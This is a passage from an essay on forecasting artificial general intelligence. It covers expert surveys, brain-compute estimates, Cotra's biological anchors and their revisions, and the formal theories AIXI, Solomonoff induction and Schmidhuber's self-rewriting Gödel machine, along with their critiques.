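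The economist Robin Hanson thinks a mind is powerful because it has many tools and pieces of knowledge, few of which matter much alone, and that AI researchers make progress by accumulating them. In 2012 he began asking researchers with about twenty years in an AI subfield how much of the distance to human level their subfield had covered in that time. Most said 5 to 10%, which at a constant pace means 200 to 400 years for the whole distance.

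That now looks far too slow, at least for the subfields that deal with language and images. It illustrates the first premise, because "5% of the way" is an opinion when there is no unit to measure it in. It doesn't refute Hanson's picture of many small tools, since the pace may have increased or the researchers may have misjudged the distance.

At the other extreme, AGI would need only one more insight. A commenter on *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* compares this to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected number of further rolls is 20 at the start and still 20 just before the roll that succeeds, so none of the earlier rolls is a milestone. The hardware-only view therefore holds only if the missing insights are few and large, which nobody has shown.

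### What Yudkowsky's essay supports

Yudkowsky makes the most detailed case that people will not be able to tell how many ideas are missing. Besides the Wright brothers, he uses the example of Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. Three years later Fermi built the first reactor. In the last few months before it ran, he knew it would work because he could see how to do it. Physicists outside the project could not see how, and nuclear power probably still felt fifty years away to them while the reactor was running.

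He concludes that the date of an invention depends on what the best-informed people know, while most forecasters have only average knowledge. Like the hardware-only camp, he doubts that anyone will have a list of the missing ideas until the work is done, so after the next breakthrough people still won't know how many more are needed.

He also thinks researchers are wrong to infer from the difficulty of their work that AGI is far off. He asked on Twitter how many years passed between the field first being able to do something with neural networks and one computer science graduate being able to do it in a week. The most common answer was five. But leading researchers work on problems that a graduate can't yet solve in a week, so their work will feel hard however close AGI is.

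At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One said that a robot would not empty a dishwasher without breaking the dishes. The other said that no program would get 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, where the best result was then 50 to 60%. Yudkowsky took the silence as a sign that the panel's confidence about the next few decades was not based on a model of future progress.

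The prediction about Winograd schemas seems to have been narrowly correct. It had a year left when Yudkowsky wrote in 2017, and language models reached about 90% on the schemas in 2019. So at least one expert could make a specific, correct prediction about the next two years, which is about as far as Yudkowsky thinks confident predictions can usually go.

Another commenter, who expected AGI later than Yudkowsky did, objected that Yudkowsky was not being probabilistic enough. The lack of anything resembling AGI in the published literature is weak evidence that no one has built it, even though a secret project may have. Yudkowsky's examples of flight and nuclear power also show less than they seem to, because they are famous partly for having surprised people. Finding out how often inventions arrive without warning would require a wider sample.

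Yudkowsky himself learned from a milestone other than hardware. When he read how DeepMind had built AlphaGo, he concluded that existing techniques would probably go further toward generality than he had expected. He had not concluded this from Deep Blue, whose methods were hard to apply to anything but chess. He does not claim that AlphaGo told him when AGI would arrive. But the hardware-only view depends on there being no signs at all, and he argues only that people can dispute every sign.

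### Does general ability arrive only with the last component?

A car that is complete except for its transmission can't drive at all. If general intelligence is like this, researchers could build nearly all of it and see almost no general ability until the end.

Human evolution gives this idea some support. One commenter on *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* points out that the human brain did not evolve to do biochemistry, nuclear engineering or computer science. People can do all three without a separate new part of the brain for each, so a common core may make them possible. Engineers who had built everything but that core might have few visible results.

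In 2020, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts published a study of how often technologies jump ahead in this way. They collected cases where people suspected sudden progress and chose a measure for each, such as the energy released per kilogram of explosive. Then they extended the earlier trend and calculated how many years of ordinary progress the new invention had delivered at once. Nuclear weapons delivered about 7,000 years of progress in energy per kilogram.

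In 37 trends, they found ten events that clearly delivered more than a century of progress at once. Besides nuclear weapons, these included the first transatlantic telegraph cable and a 1987 superconductor that worked at much higher temperatures than earlier ones. They found another 53 jumps that were smaller or less certain. Some famous inventions produced no large jump in the trend examined. American deaths from syphilis, for example, did not suddenly fall by ten years' worth of progress when penicillin arrived. The ratings of the best chess programs also made no ten-year jump between 1984 and 2018.

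Grace and colleagues went looking for sudden progress, so large jumps are probably rarer among technologies in general than in their sample. That rarity is evidence against AGI arriving with no visible improvement beforehand. But people who think only hardware can be measured in advance can still reasonably reply that a smooth curve of chess ratings doesn't show what to measure for AGI, or where on the curve AGI would be.

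A third commenter on Yudkowsky's essay describes a middle case. Suppose human-level AI needs three abilities, A, B and C, and researchers achieve them in that order. General ability would then arrive suddenly, with C, but A and B would have been visible for years. Only someone who knew C was the last one could use them as milestones.

### Has hardware already passed the brain?

The brain is a useful target only if people can agree on how much calculation it does. In 1998, the roboticist Hans Moravec published an estimate based on the retina. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. A robot's vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take about 10^9 instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated 10^14 instructions a second for the whole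 brain.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil counted connections instead. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations a second.

Joe Carlsmith made a much more thorough attempt for Open Philanthropy in 2020. In one of his four methods, he assumed 10^14 to 10^15 synapses (the connections between neurons), each receiving a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second. He allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal. Multiplying these figures gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. He thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10^21 at less than 10%.

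Nvidia's B200, an AI chip that data centres began installing in large numbers in 2025, can do about 2.2 × 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used to train AI.

| Estimate of the brain | Operations per second | B200 chips needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end of the synapse method | 10^13 | 0.005 |
| Moravec | 10^14 | 0.05 |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10^15 | 0.5 |
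| Kurzweil | 2 × 10^16 | 9 |
| Carlsmith, high end of the synapse method | 10^17 | 45 |
| Carlsmith, less than 10% chance of needing more | 10^21 | 450,000 |

One chip is therefore faster than the brain on some of these estimates, and a few dozen are enough to match it on most of them. The comparison favours the chip because it ignores memory. If each synapse takes one byte to describe, the brain holds 10^14 to 10^15 bytes, and storing that much would take roughly 500 to 5,000 B200s.

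The largest computers passed most of these levels long ago, but passing them did not mark a turning point for AI. In 2008 Roadrunner, a supercomputer for simulating nuclear weapons, became the first machine to sustain 10^15 operations a second. Supercomputers passed Kurzweil's figure in 2013 and 10^17 in 2018.

One explanation is that the brain does more than these estimates assume. If so, hardware is a less useful milestone, because the uncertainty spans decades. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, getting from 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second for the same money takes 33 years, and getting to 10^21 takes 66.

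Another explanation is that the software is missing. Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, reports that most of the AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the main bottleneck. As an example, he says computers had probably matched the power of a honeybee's brain for quite a while, but nobody could build a tiny robot that finds its own energy and works with others to build a home in the wild. Some forecasters allow for the software by adding a few years to the date when they expect sufficient hardware, but all the allowances Muehlhauser had seen seemed to be based on gut feeling.

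If software is the bottleneck, then once there is enough hardware, adding more is no better evidence of progress towards AGI than adding electric power. Reaching that threshold is also poor evidence because hardware is easy to forecast. Anyone who trusts the trend already knows roughly when hardware will reach it and has taken that into account.

Muehlhauser doubts that even hardware has a clear unit of measurement. Operations per second leave out improvements that may matter more, such as better algorithms. Recent progress in deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) came from particular algorithms that happened to suit graphics chips, and he sees no clean way to separate the contribution of the algorithms from that of the chips.

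Still, the early thresholds may have mattered without anyone noticing. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022) points out that researchers had proposed many successful deep learning methods decades before there was enough compute to make them competitive. Moravec and Kurzweil also estimated the wrong quantity for this purpose. They estimated the computing speed needed to run something like a brain, but training the system first takes far more calculation.

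### How biological anchors turn compute into a date

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated the compute needed to train a "transformative" AI model, meaning one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did if people ran many copies of it. This is not quite the same as AGI. She shared the work as a *Draft report on AI timelines* and warned that the numbers were "very much in flux".

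She first estimates how much compute it would take to train such a model with the algorithms of 2020, and then estimates when someone will be able to afford it. For the first estimate, she uses the brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asks how much computation it took to "train" one. That question can be understood in several ways, so she gives six answers, which she calls biological anchors.

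| Anchor | What it assumes | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much calculation as a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A model as powerful as the brain, which can learn from seconds or minutes of experience at a time | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A model as powerful as the brain, with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
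| Neural network, medium horizon | The same as for the short horizon, but with hours or days of experience at a time | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same again, but with weeks to decades at a time | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much calculation as all nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The weights add up to 90% because Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that all six anchors are much too low. The highest median is ten trillion times the lowest.

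The evolution anchor is the easiest to calculate. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals with neurons were alive at any time, and that the average one did as much calculation as a nematode worm, or about 10^4 FLOP per second. Over roughly a billion years, or somewhat more than 10^16 seconds, that comes to about 10^41 FLOP.

The lifetime anchor multiplies 10^15 FLOP per second by 32 years, or about 10^9 seconds, to get 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised this estimate substantially, partly because human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. The low figure also implied that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, had used nearly enough compute to be transformative, even though AlphaStar was plainly not transformative.

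The neural network anchors depend on the "effective horizon length", which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. Cotra measures experience in subjective seconds. One subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in a second. The training compute is then:

FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points

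For example, 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, 30 subjective seconds per data point and 3 × 10^14 data points multiply to about 10^32 FLOP. If feedback on the model's performance takes a thousand times as long to arrive, training needs a thousand times the compute. Cotra considered this delay, called the horizon length, her largest source of uncertainty, with possible values from one subjective second to a billion.

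To estimate when someone could afford the training, she combined three trends. She expected spending on the largest training runs to double every two years after 2025, until it reached 1% of the richest country's GDP. She expected the price of computing to halve about every two and a half years, and better algorithms to halve the compute required every two to three years. Together, these trends would increase a project's "effective compute" (its compute adjusted for better algorithms) about 2.5-fold a year.

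Suppose a model needs 10^34 FLOP and a project can already afford 10^26. The amount it can afford has to grow by a factor of 10^8, which takes about 20 years at 2.5-fold a year. Cotra repeated this calculation for the whole range of possible requirements. For each year, she then added up the probabilities of the requirements that someone could afford by then. The total was about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

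### Objections to the anchors

Yudkowsky rejected this forecasting method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and computers use their resources so differently that the amount one needs is a poor guide to the amount the other needs. He also thought that if existing AI techniques would take until the 2050s to reach AGI, researchers would probably find better ones before then, making the calculation irrelevant.

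He also brought up Platt's Law, the joke that every AI forecast puts human-level AI thirty years away. *Bio Anchors*, a summary of the dispute, lists Moravec's 1988 prediction of 2010, which was 22 years away, the novelist Vernor Vinge's 1993 prediction of 2023, 30 years away, and Cotra's prediction of 2052, 32 years away. The pattern is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't identify an error. It is also fairly loose, since in 1999 Moravec moved his date to 2040, 41 years away, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

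Jennifer Lin explains in *Biological Anchors external review* why the evolution anchor may not be a safe upper limit, even though evolution did produce intelligence. To repeat the search with computers, researchers would need a set of possible designs that they can search efficiently and that includes one capable of AGI. Nobody knows how to specify such a set. Even the most cautious anchor therefore assumes that someone has already solved part of the software problem.

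Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, defended Cotra's framework because it assumes so little. Someone who thinks data is the real bottleneck, for example, can raise the compute requirement and change how fast it falls. He later recalled getting a median of about 2030 when he put his own numbers into Cotra's spreadsheet. Yudkowsky replied that if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, people are probably starting from an intuition and looking for numbers to fit it. Kokotajlo agreed that this is a common failing, but said playing with the model had changed his intuitions.

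Cold Takes, the blog of Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, makes a more modest case that depends less on the exact numbers. It argues that if the trends continue, even some of Cotra's most extreme requirements will probably become affordable this century. This is a good reason to take the possibility of AGI this century seriously, but it doesn't give us a way to recognise when AGI is five years away.

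### What the forecast got wrong

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander compares Cotra's forecast with what happened. Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing, so she more or less predicted the boom in data centres. But she underestimated algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and they became about three times as efficient each year. On Alexander's figures, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and a later forecaster, Tom Davidson, had expected 3.6-fold.

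The hardware trends held up, but the forecast failed on algorithmic progress, which depends on people having ideas and which Cotra had said she spent less time on than any other part of the model. That failure fits the hardware-only view, although algorithmic progress was measurable, and a better measurement would have corrected most of the error.

The growth rate matters so much because it compounds every year. If effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it takes about 33 years to cross the 13 orders of magnitude between the lowest and highest anchors. At 10.7-fold a year it takes less than 13 years, so it matters less which anchor is right when growth is faster.

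Alexander also reports that the odd anchors made little difference, because the high and low ones cancel out. Keeping only the human-brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the predicted date. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) compares this to an economist who includes both the return of Christ and the arrival of helpful aliens in next year's growth forecast. The two might cancel out, but nobody would trust the rest of the forecast. This is a fair criticism of the reasoning, although it doesn't show that the middle anchors were wrong.

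The two also disagree about whether the new methods Yudkowsky expected have arrived. From 2024, AI companies improved their models by letting them do more calculation while answering a question, not only during training. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* counts this as the kind of change Yudkowsky expected, because it altered how ability grows with compute. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander calls it a kink in the trend, too small to count. He still gives Yudkowsky credit for expecting AGI sooner than Cotra did.

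A year earlier, *Takeoff Speeds Update* (2025) had revised Davidson's model, which builds on Cotra's and adds the effect of AI systems speeding up AI research. In Davidson's model, the whole economy was automated in about 2040. Raising the growth of effective compute from 2.5-fold to 12-fold a year moved that date to late 2034.

The update then replaced Davidson's estimate of the compute required with one that assumed the AI systems of late 2024 could do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and worked upwards from there. This reduced the requirement from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32. Together the two changes moved the date to late 2028, or to about 2030 on average across scenarios that allow for slower growth. The 2.5% is a rough guess by the update's own account, but it concerns what AI systems can do rather than the brain.

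Later forecasters have gone further in this direction. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a model that still uses effective compute but bases its target on time horizons, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Its first target is an AI so useful for programming that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. Cotra, who now works at METR, which measures these time horizons, says in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her January forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. These forecasters still count FLOP, but they no longer hold the hardware-only view, because they use the abilities of systems that fall short of AGI to estimate how much compute AGI will need.

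## Can general intelligence be written down as a mathematical formula?

The best-known attempt to write general intelligence as a formula is AIXI, an equation that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published in 2000. It defines an ideal agent, where an agent is anything that takes in information and acts. AIXI combines Solomonoff's method of prediction with a rule for choosing actions.

Hutter (2003) argues in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that AI needs such a definition because unlimited computing power would not be enough. He points out that a computer without limits could easily play perfect chess, but driving a car or surviving in the wild would still be hard because nobody had stated those problems precisely enough for a computer to solve them. If he is right, defining the problem is a necessary step towards AGI, however powerful the hardware.

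### Measuring simplicity in bits

A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Alan Turing described the first one on paper in 1936. A program is a string of bits (0s and 1s), and its length is the number of bits.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal computer print x:

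K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

Here U is the computer, p is a program and ℓ(p) is its length. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print 0 in a loop. Most strings have no such short program. There are 2^100 strings of 100 bits but fewer than 2^90 programs shorter than 90 bits, so at most one string in 1,024 has a program that short.

K depends on the choice of computer, but only by a limited amount. If a 300-bit program lets computer V imitate computer U, then K for any string is at most 300 bits higher on V than on U. No program can calculate K for every string, because there is no general way to tell whether a running program will ever stop.

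### Predicting with every program at once

Solomonoff induction predicts how a sequence will continue by consulting every program whose output begins with the data so far. Each program gets a weight of 2^−ℓ(p), which is the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The total weight behind the data x is:

M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

To find the probability that the next bit is 1, divide the weight of the programs that continue with a 1 by this total.

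*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives an example of two rules that fit the same data. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 fits the rule 2k, where k is the position of each number. It also fits 2k^4 − 20k^3 + 70k^2 − 98k + 48. The first rule gives 10 as the next number, and the second gives 58.

Suppose the first rule takes a 10-bit program and the second a 20-bit program (real ones would be longer). Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/1,048,576, so the shorter program gets 1,024 times as much weight. If these were the only two programs that fit, the probability of 10 would be 1,024 in 1,025, or 99.9%. But if the next number were 58, the shorter program would be ruled out and the longer one would have all the remaining weight.

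This method can make only a limited number of mistakes. Suppose a K-bit program generates a sequence of 0s and 1s, and the predictor always picks the digit whose programs have more total weight. Each time it is wrong, the programs that predicted the wrong digit drop out, and they held at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1, so after n mistakes at most 2^−n is left. The program that generates the sequence never drops out, and its weight is 2^−K, so n can't be larger than K. If a 20-bit program generates the sequence, the predictor makes at most 20 mistakes, however long the sequence is.

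Solomonoff proved a similar result for data with a random element, such as the tosses of a biased coin:

Σ E[(M_t − μ_t)^2] ≤ ½ × ln 2 × K(μ)

M_t is the probability that the method assigns to a 1 at step t, μ_t is the true probability, and E is the average over everything that might happen. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that calculates the true probabilities. If that program has 1,000 bits, the squared errors add up to at most 347 over infinitely many steps, so they must shrink towards zero.

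The guarantee applies to any source of data whose probabilities a computer could calculate, but it doesn't cover when the mistakes will come. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that if the shortest program has more bits than there are predictions to make, every prediction could be wrong.

### From prediction to action

AIXI has to choose actions as well as predict. It interacts with its environment in cycles, and in each cycle it acts, then receives an observation and a reward. Its choice in cycle k is:

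aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^−ℓ(q)

| Part of the equation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| aₖ | The action in cycle k, such as moving a limb |
| oₖ | The observation that follows, such as a camera image |
| rₖ | The reward that follows, which is a number |
| m | The last cycle of the agent's life, which is also its planning horizon |
| [rₖ + … + rₘ] | The total reward from now until the end |
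| Σ(q) 2^−ℓ(q) | The total weight of the programs q that would respond to the actions a₁ to aₘ with exactly these observations and rewards |
| Σ(oₖrₖ) | Adds up the possible results of an action, each multiplied by its weight |
| max(aₖ) | Picks the action with the highest result ("arg max" returns the action itself) |

Each program q is a hypothesis about how the environment works. As in Solomonoff induction, shorter programs get more weight, and programs inconsistent with what has happened get no weight. The "max" and "Σ" steps alternate because the agent sees the result of each action before it chooses the next.

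For example, suppose an agent can pull one of two levers in each cycle, and only two programs still fit its experience. Lever A gives a reward of 1 under both programs. Lever B gives no reward under the first program, which is 10 bits long, and a reward of 3 under the second, which is 12 bits long. Because the first program is two bits shorter, it has four times the weight of the second, so their probabilities are 80% and 20%.

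With one cycle left, A is worth 1 and B is worth 20% of 3, or 0.6, so the agent pulls A. With three cycles left, pulling A every time is worth 3. If the agent tries B first, there is an 80% chance that it gets nothing and goes back to A for a total of 2, and a 20% chance that it stays with B for a total of 9. The average is 3.4, so the agent tries B. It explores without a separate rule for curiosity, because what it learns from trying B raises its expected total.

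### A score for intelligence

Legg and Hutter turned the same ingredients into a measure of intelligence. They collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and concluded that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ(μ) 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ)

Here π is an agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment and is at most 1. The sum covers every computable environment whose total reward stays within that limit, and each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

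Two environments adapted from theirs show how the weights matter. In the alternating game, the agent chooses "up" or "down" and earns 2^−k in cycle k if its choice differs from the previous one. In the slide game, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide or climb it, and after a climb it slides down in the next cycle. It earns 2^−(k+4) for resting in cycle k, nothing for climbing, and 2^−k for sliding down in cycle k.

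Suppose one agent remembers its last action but maximises only the next reward. It learns to alternate but never climbs the slide. A second agent plans two steps ahead but can't remember its last action, so it climbs the slide but can only guess in the alternating game. The program lengths in this table are invented.

| | Weight | Agent with memory | Agent with foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in the alternating game (6 bits) | 1/64 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
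| Reward in the slide game (8 bits) | 1/256 | 1/16 | 1/3 |
| Weighted total | | 0.0081 | 0.0052 |
| Weighted total if the two lengths were swapped | | 0.0029 | 0.0062 |

The agent with memory ranks higher because it does better in the simpler environment. If the slide game were the simpler one, the order would reverse.

Legg and Hutter's own examples are easier to rank, because each of their learning agents can exploit every pattern the previous one can, plus some more. They also rank Deep Blue, which can only play chess, below a very basic learning program. AIXI gets the highest possible score by construction.

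They did not know how well a human would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, and they thought some learning programs might not be far behind humans on this measure. This makes the measure hard to use for AGI as defined here, which has to do human cognitive work. Someone who could calculate a machine's score exactly would still not know what score to look for.

### The Gödel machine

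AIXI has a fixed rule for choosing actions, but Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, is a design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the machine as starting with an ordinary problem solver, which may be quite bad, and a proof searcher, which looks for proofs from a list of axioms, or statements accepted without proof.

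The axioms describe the hardware, the machine's starting code and whatever its builders know about the environment. They also include a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes and takes into account the resources that computing uses. The proof searcher looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now would score higher than keeping the current code. When it finds both, the machine switches, and the new program may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

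Schmidhuber proved that any such switch is "globally optimal", because the proof that triggers it must show that switching now has a higher expected score than keeping the current code and continuing to search for something better. Suppose the machine finds a rewrite that would raise its expected score from 100 to 105. If it could expect 110 by continuing to search, it won't switch.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so there may be improvements whose value the machine can never prove. It also has to ignore any rewrite whose proof would take too long to find. The optimality depends on the axioms, so a machine with a false axiom about its environment could prove that a harmful change is useful.

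Schmidhuber replied that these restrictions should not worry us, since humans can't do much either if there is no proof. But engineers routinely adopt improvements on the basis of tests, without proof. Google DeepMind kept AlphaEvolve's changes to Gemini's training because they measurably saved time. In 2025 researchers at Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia presented the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding program that rewrites its own code. They dropped the proof requirement and tested each new version on programming tasks.

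In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, Schmidhuber said of recursive self-improvement that "the provably optimal way of doing this was published in 2003". This is fair if "optimal" is meant in the narrow sense of his theorem. He also thought it quite likely that, within a few decades, an AI of human level or below would make itself massively superhuman within hours or days, mostly because "some of our own work seems to be almost there". The theorem doesn't support that forecast, because it gives no estimate of how long the search for a proof would take.

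### What the advocates concluded

The other advocates also made strong claims. In April 2000, Hutter wrote in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* that he had strong arguments that his model was "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". In 2007, Legg and Hutter said their equation captured machine intelligence "in the broadest reasonable sense". In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter called AIXI a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem. The quotation marks are his, and he described AIXI as a theory or definition rather than an algorithm.

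Legg and Joel Veness argued in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that without a more precise definition of intelligence, the field would "lack reliable techniques for measuring progress". Those who see hardware as the only recognisable milestone could agree, but Legg and Veness thought they had a candidate for the definition.

If Hutter found the formula in 2000, it was a poor sign that AGI was near, since AGI did not arrive within five years or even twenty. The formula could still be a necessary component of AGI. It is also arguably part of the general theory Solomonoff was waiting for, although he wanted that theory to cover real computers too.

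Other researchers did not accept the measure as an advance. Legg and Hutter report that the most common criticism was that it was obviously wrong, and the second most common was that it was obviously right and already known. This is a problem for anyone who expects to recognise the right formula when it appears. Mathematicians can't check whether the AIXI equation describes intelligence the way they can check a theorem about it.

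### The choice of computer

The most serious technical objection is that AIXI depends on the choice of universal computer. Every program length in the equation is specific to one computer, and something that needs a long program on that computer may need only a short one on another. Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that this could change how their measure ranks two agents, as swapping the program lengths did in the slide example.

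The choice of computer matters little for prediction in the long run. A different computer adds at most a fixed number of mistakes, because the predictor sees the next digit whether or not it guessed correctly. An agent, however, sees only the results of the actions it takes. If it starts with a false belief about an action, it may never try that action and so never discover that the belief is false. *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, by Laurent Orseau, proved in 2010 that AIXI can be suboptimal for this kind of reason.

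Jan Leike, then Hutter's doctoral student, and Hutter showed in 2015 that the starting weights can be chosen to make AIXI follow almost any fixed policy. They called such a set of weights a dogmatic prior. Suppose the policy is to do nothing, and the agent expects this to bring an average reward of 0.2 per cycle, where the maximum is 1. The weights give a probability of about 91% to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent does nothing, but gives zero reward for ever once the agent does anything else.

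Acting is then worth at most 9% of 1, or 0.09. This is less than 0.2, so the agent does nothing. While it does nothing, the special environment looks exactly like a normal one, so the 91% never falls. Leike and Hutter call the punishment "hell". In the same way, they could make AIXI predict only a third of the bits in a sequence correctly, when tossing a coin would get half right.

They also found that if AIXI has a finite lifetime, there is a universal computer on which it rates every action as equally good. AIXI's score on Legg and Hutter's measure comes arbitrarily close to the minimum on some computers, while an agent that does nothing comes arbitrarily close to the maximum on others.

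In 2002 Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The proof was correct, but 13 years passed before anyone published a proof that this property does not set AIXI apart. Leike and Hutter then showed that every agent is Pareto optimal. For any agent, however stupid, some environments reward exactly what it does and punish everything else, so no agent that acts differently can match it in all of them. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is "a relative theory", because no meaningful proof of its optimality was left that did not depend on the choice of computer.

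One reply is that these computers are contrived, and a sensible person would choose an ordinary one. Legg and Hutter had expected the choice between simple computers to make little difference to highly intelligent agents. The 2015 results don't refute this, since they show only that bad choices exist. But it is hard to say exactly what makes a computer ordinary. Even the dogmatic computer in the example above needs at most four extra bits to run any program written for the normal one. Markus Müller tried to find the most natural universal computers by comparing how easily each can imitate the others, but proved that this method gives no answer.

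Another reply is to make the agent explore more. Tor Lattimore designed BayesExp, an agent that adds bursts of exploration to AIXI. In every computable environment, its average performance eventually approaches the best possible from wherever it has ended up, regardless of which computer its designer chose. To achieve this, it has to try actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet this standard by getting stuck in a trap where even the best possible agent could do no better.

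*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to giving simple environments more weight at all. It supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects Legg and Hutter's reason for the weights, which is Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data.

Legg and Hutter defend the principle with a story. A man lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks you, "Yes or no?" You keep the note if you say yes and lose it if you say no. By the thirteenth note, the intelligent answer is yes, even if the man secretly plans to shoot you for giving it. They conclude that a test should reward agents for making the best guess from what they know, even if that guess sometimes turns out badly.

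This is a good argument for using some principle to choose between explanations, but it doesn't show that each extra bit should halve the weight. Part of the preference for simplicity is unavoidable, because there are infinitely many programs and their weights can't add up to more than 1, so all but a finite number must have very small weights. But the weights of the short programs, which matter most, can still be chosen freely. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook that Hutter published with David Quarel and Elliot Catt in 2024, still builds on Solomonoff's weights.

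### An agent outside its world

In Hutter's equations, the agent and the environment exchange signals, but each has a private memory that the other can't read or change. A real machine's memory, however, consists of chips in the same world that the machine acts on, so a falling hammer can break them.

AIXI can't consider the true explanation of a world that contains AIXI, because its hypotheses are all programs that a computer could run, and no computer can run AIXI. If two AIXI agents played a game against each other, neither would have its opponent among its hypotheses. Each could find programs that imitate the other for a while, but the proof that AIXI will learn to predict correctly would no longer apply.

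AIXI also plans as if it will choose perfectly in every later cycle. Suppose it could take a drug that gives a small reward now and ruins its judgement afterwards. A person would weigh the bad decisions that follow against the reward. AIXI's equation leaves them out, because every future action in it is the best one. AIXI could learn only from experience that the drug tends to come before low rewards, and a single dose might already do too much harm. Abram Demski, whom Kruel had interviewed, and Scott Garrabrant wrote about such problems in their essay *Embedded Agency* (2018).

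In 2012 Hutter suggested that self-awareness, in a technical sense, might only require an agent to have and use a model of itself, and he left open whether AIXI has one. The Gödel machine comes closer to meeting this requirement because its axioms include a description of its own code. A program can contain a complete description of itself without circularity, just as some programs print their own text.

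Researchers have since tried to put AIXI inside its world. In 2016 Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein described agents that can reason about other agents as powerful as themselves. They used a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device itself. The oracle avoids contradictions by answering some questions at random. An agent that uses it can consider hypotheses in which the world contains agents like itself.

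More recent work has confirmed the objection and made progress on it. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Cole Wyeth and Hutter prove that some of the failures critics had described occur in a variant of AIXI that treats its own actions as part of the data. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, including Hutter, describe agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. These agents are uncertain about themselves in the same way as they are about the rest of the world, and several of them can form consistent predictions about one another.

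The original equation leaves out something a real-world machine would need, and its inventor has spent part of the past few years helping to supply it. A forecaster who took the equation as the finished formula in 2000 would have been too early. It is less clear how much this omission matters for AGI, because a machine could probably do much human work with only a rough model of itself, as people do.

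### Reward as the only goal

AIXI's only goal is to collect reward. Legg and Hutter chose reward because it is general. An animal trainer can use treats to teach a dog many tricks, although in a narrow sense the dog only wants treats. In the same way, a designer can reward an agent for winning a game or solving a puzzle.

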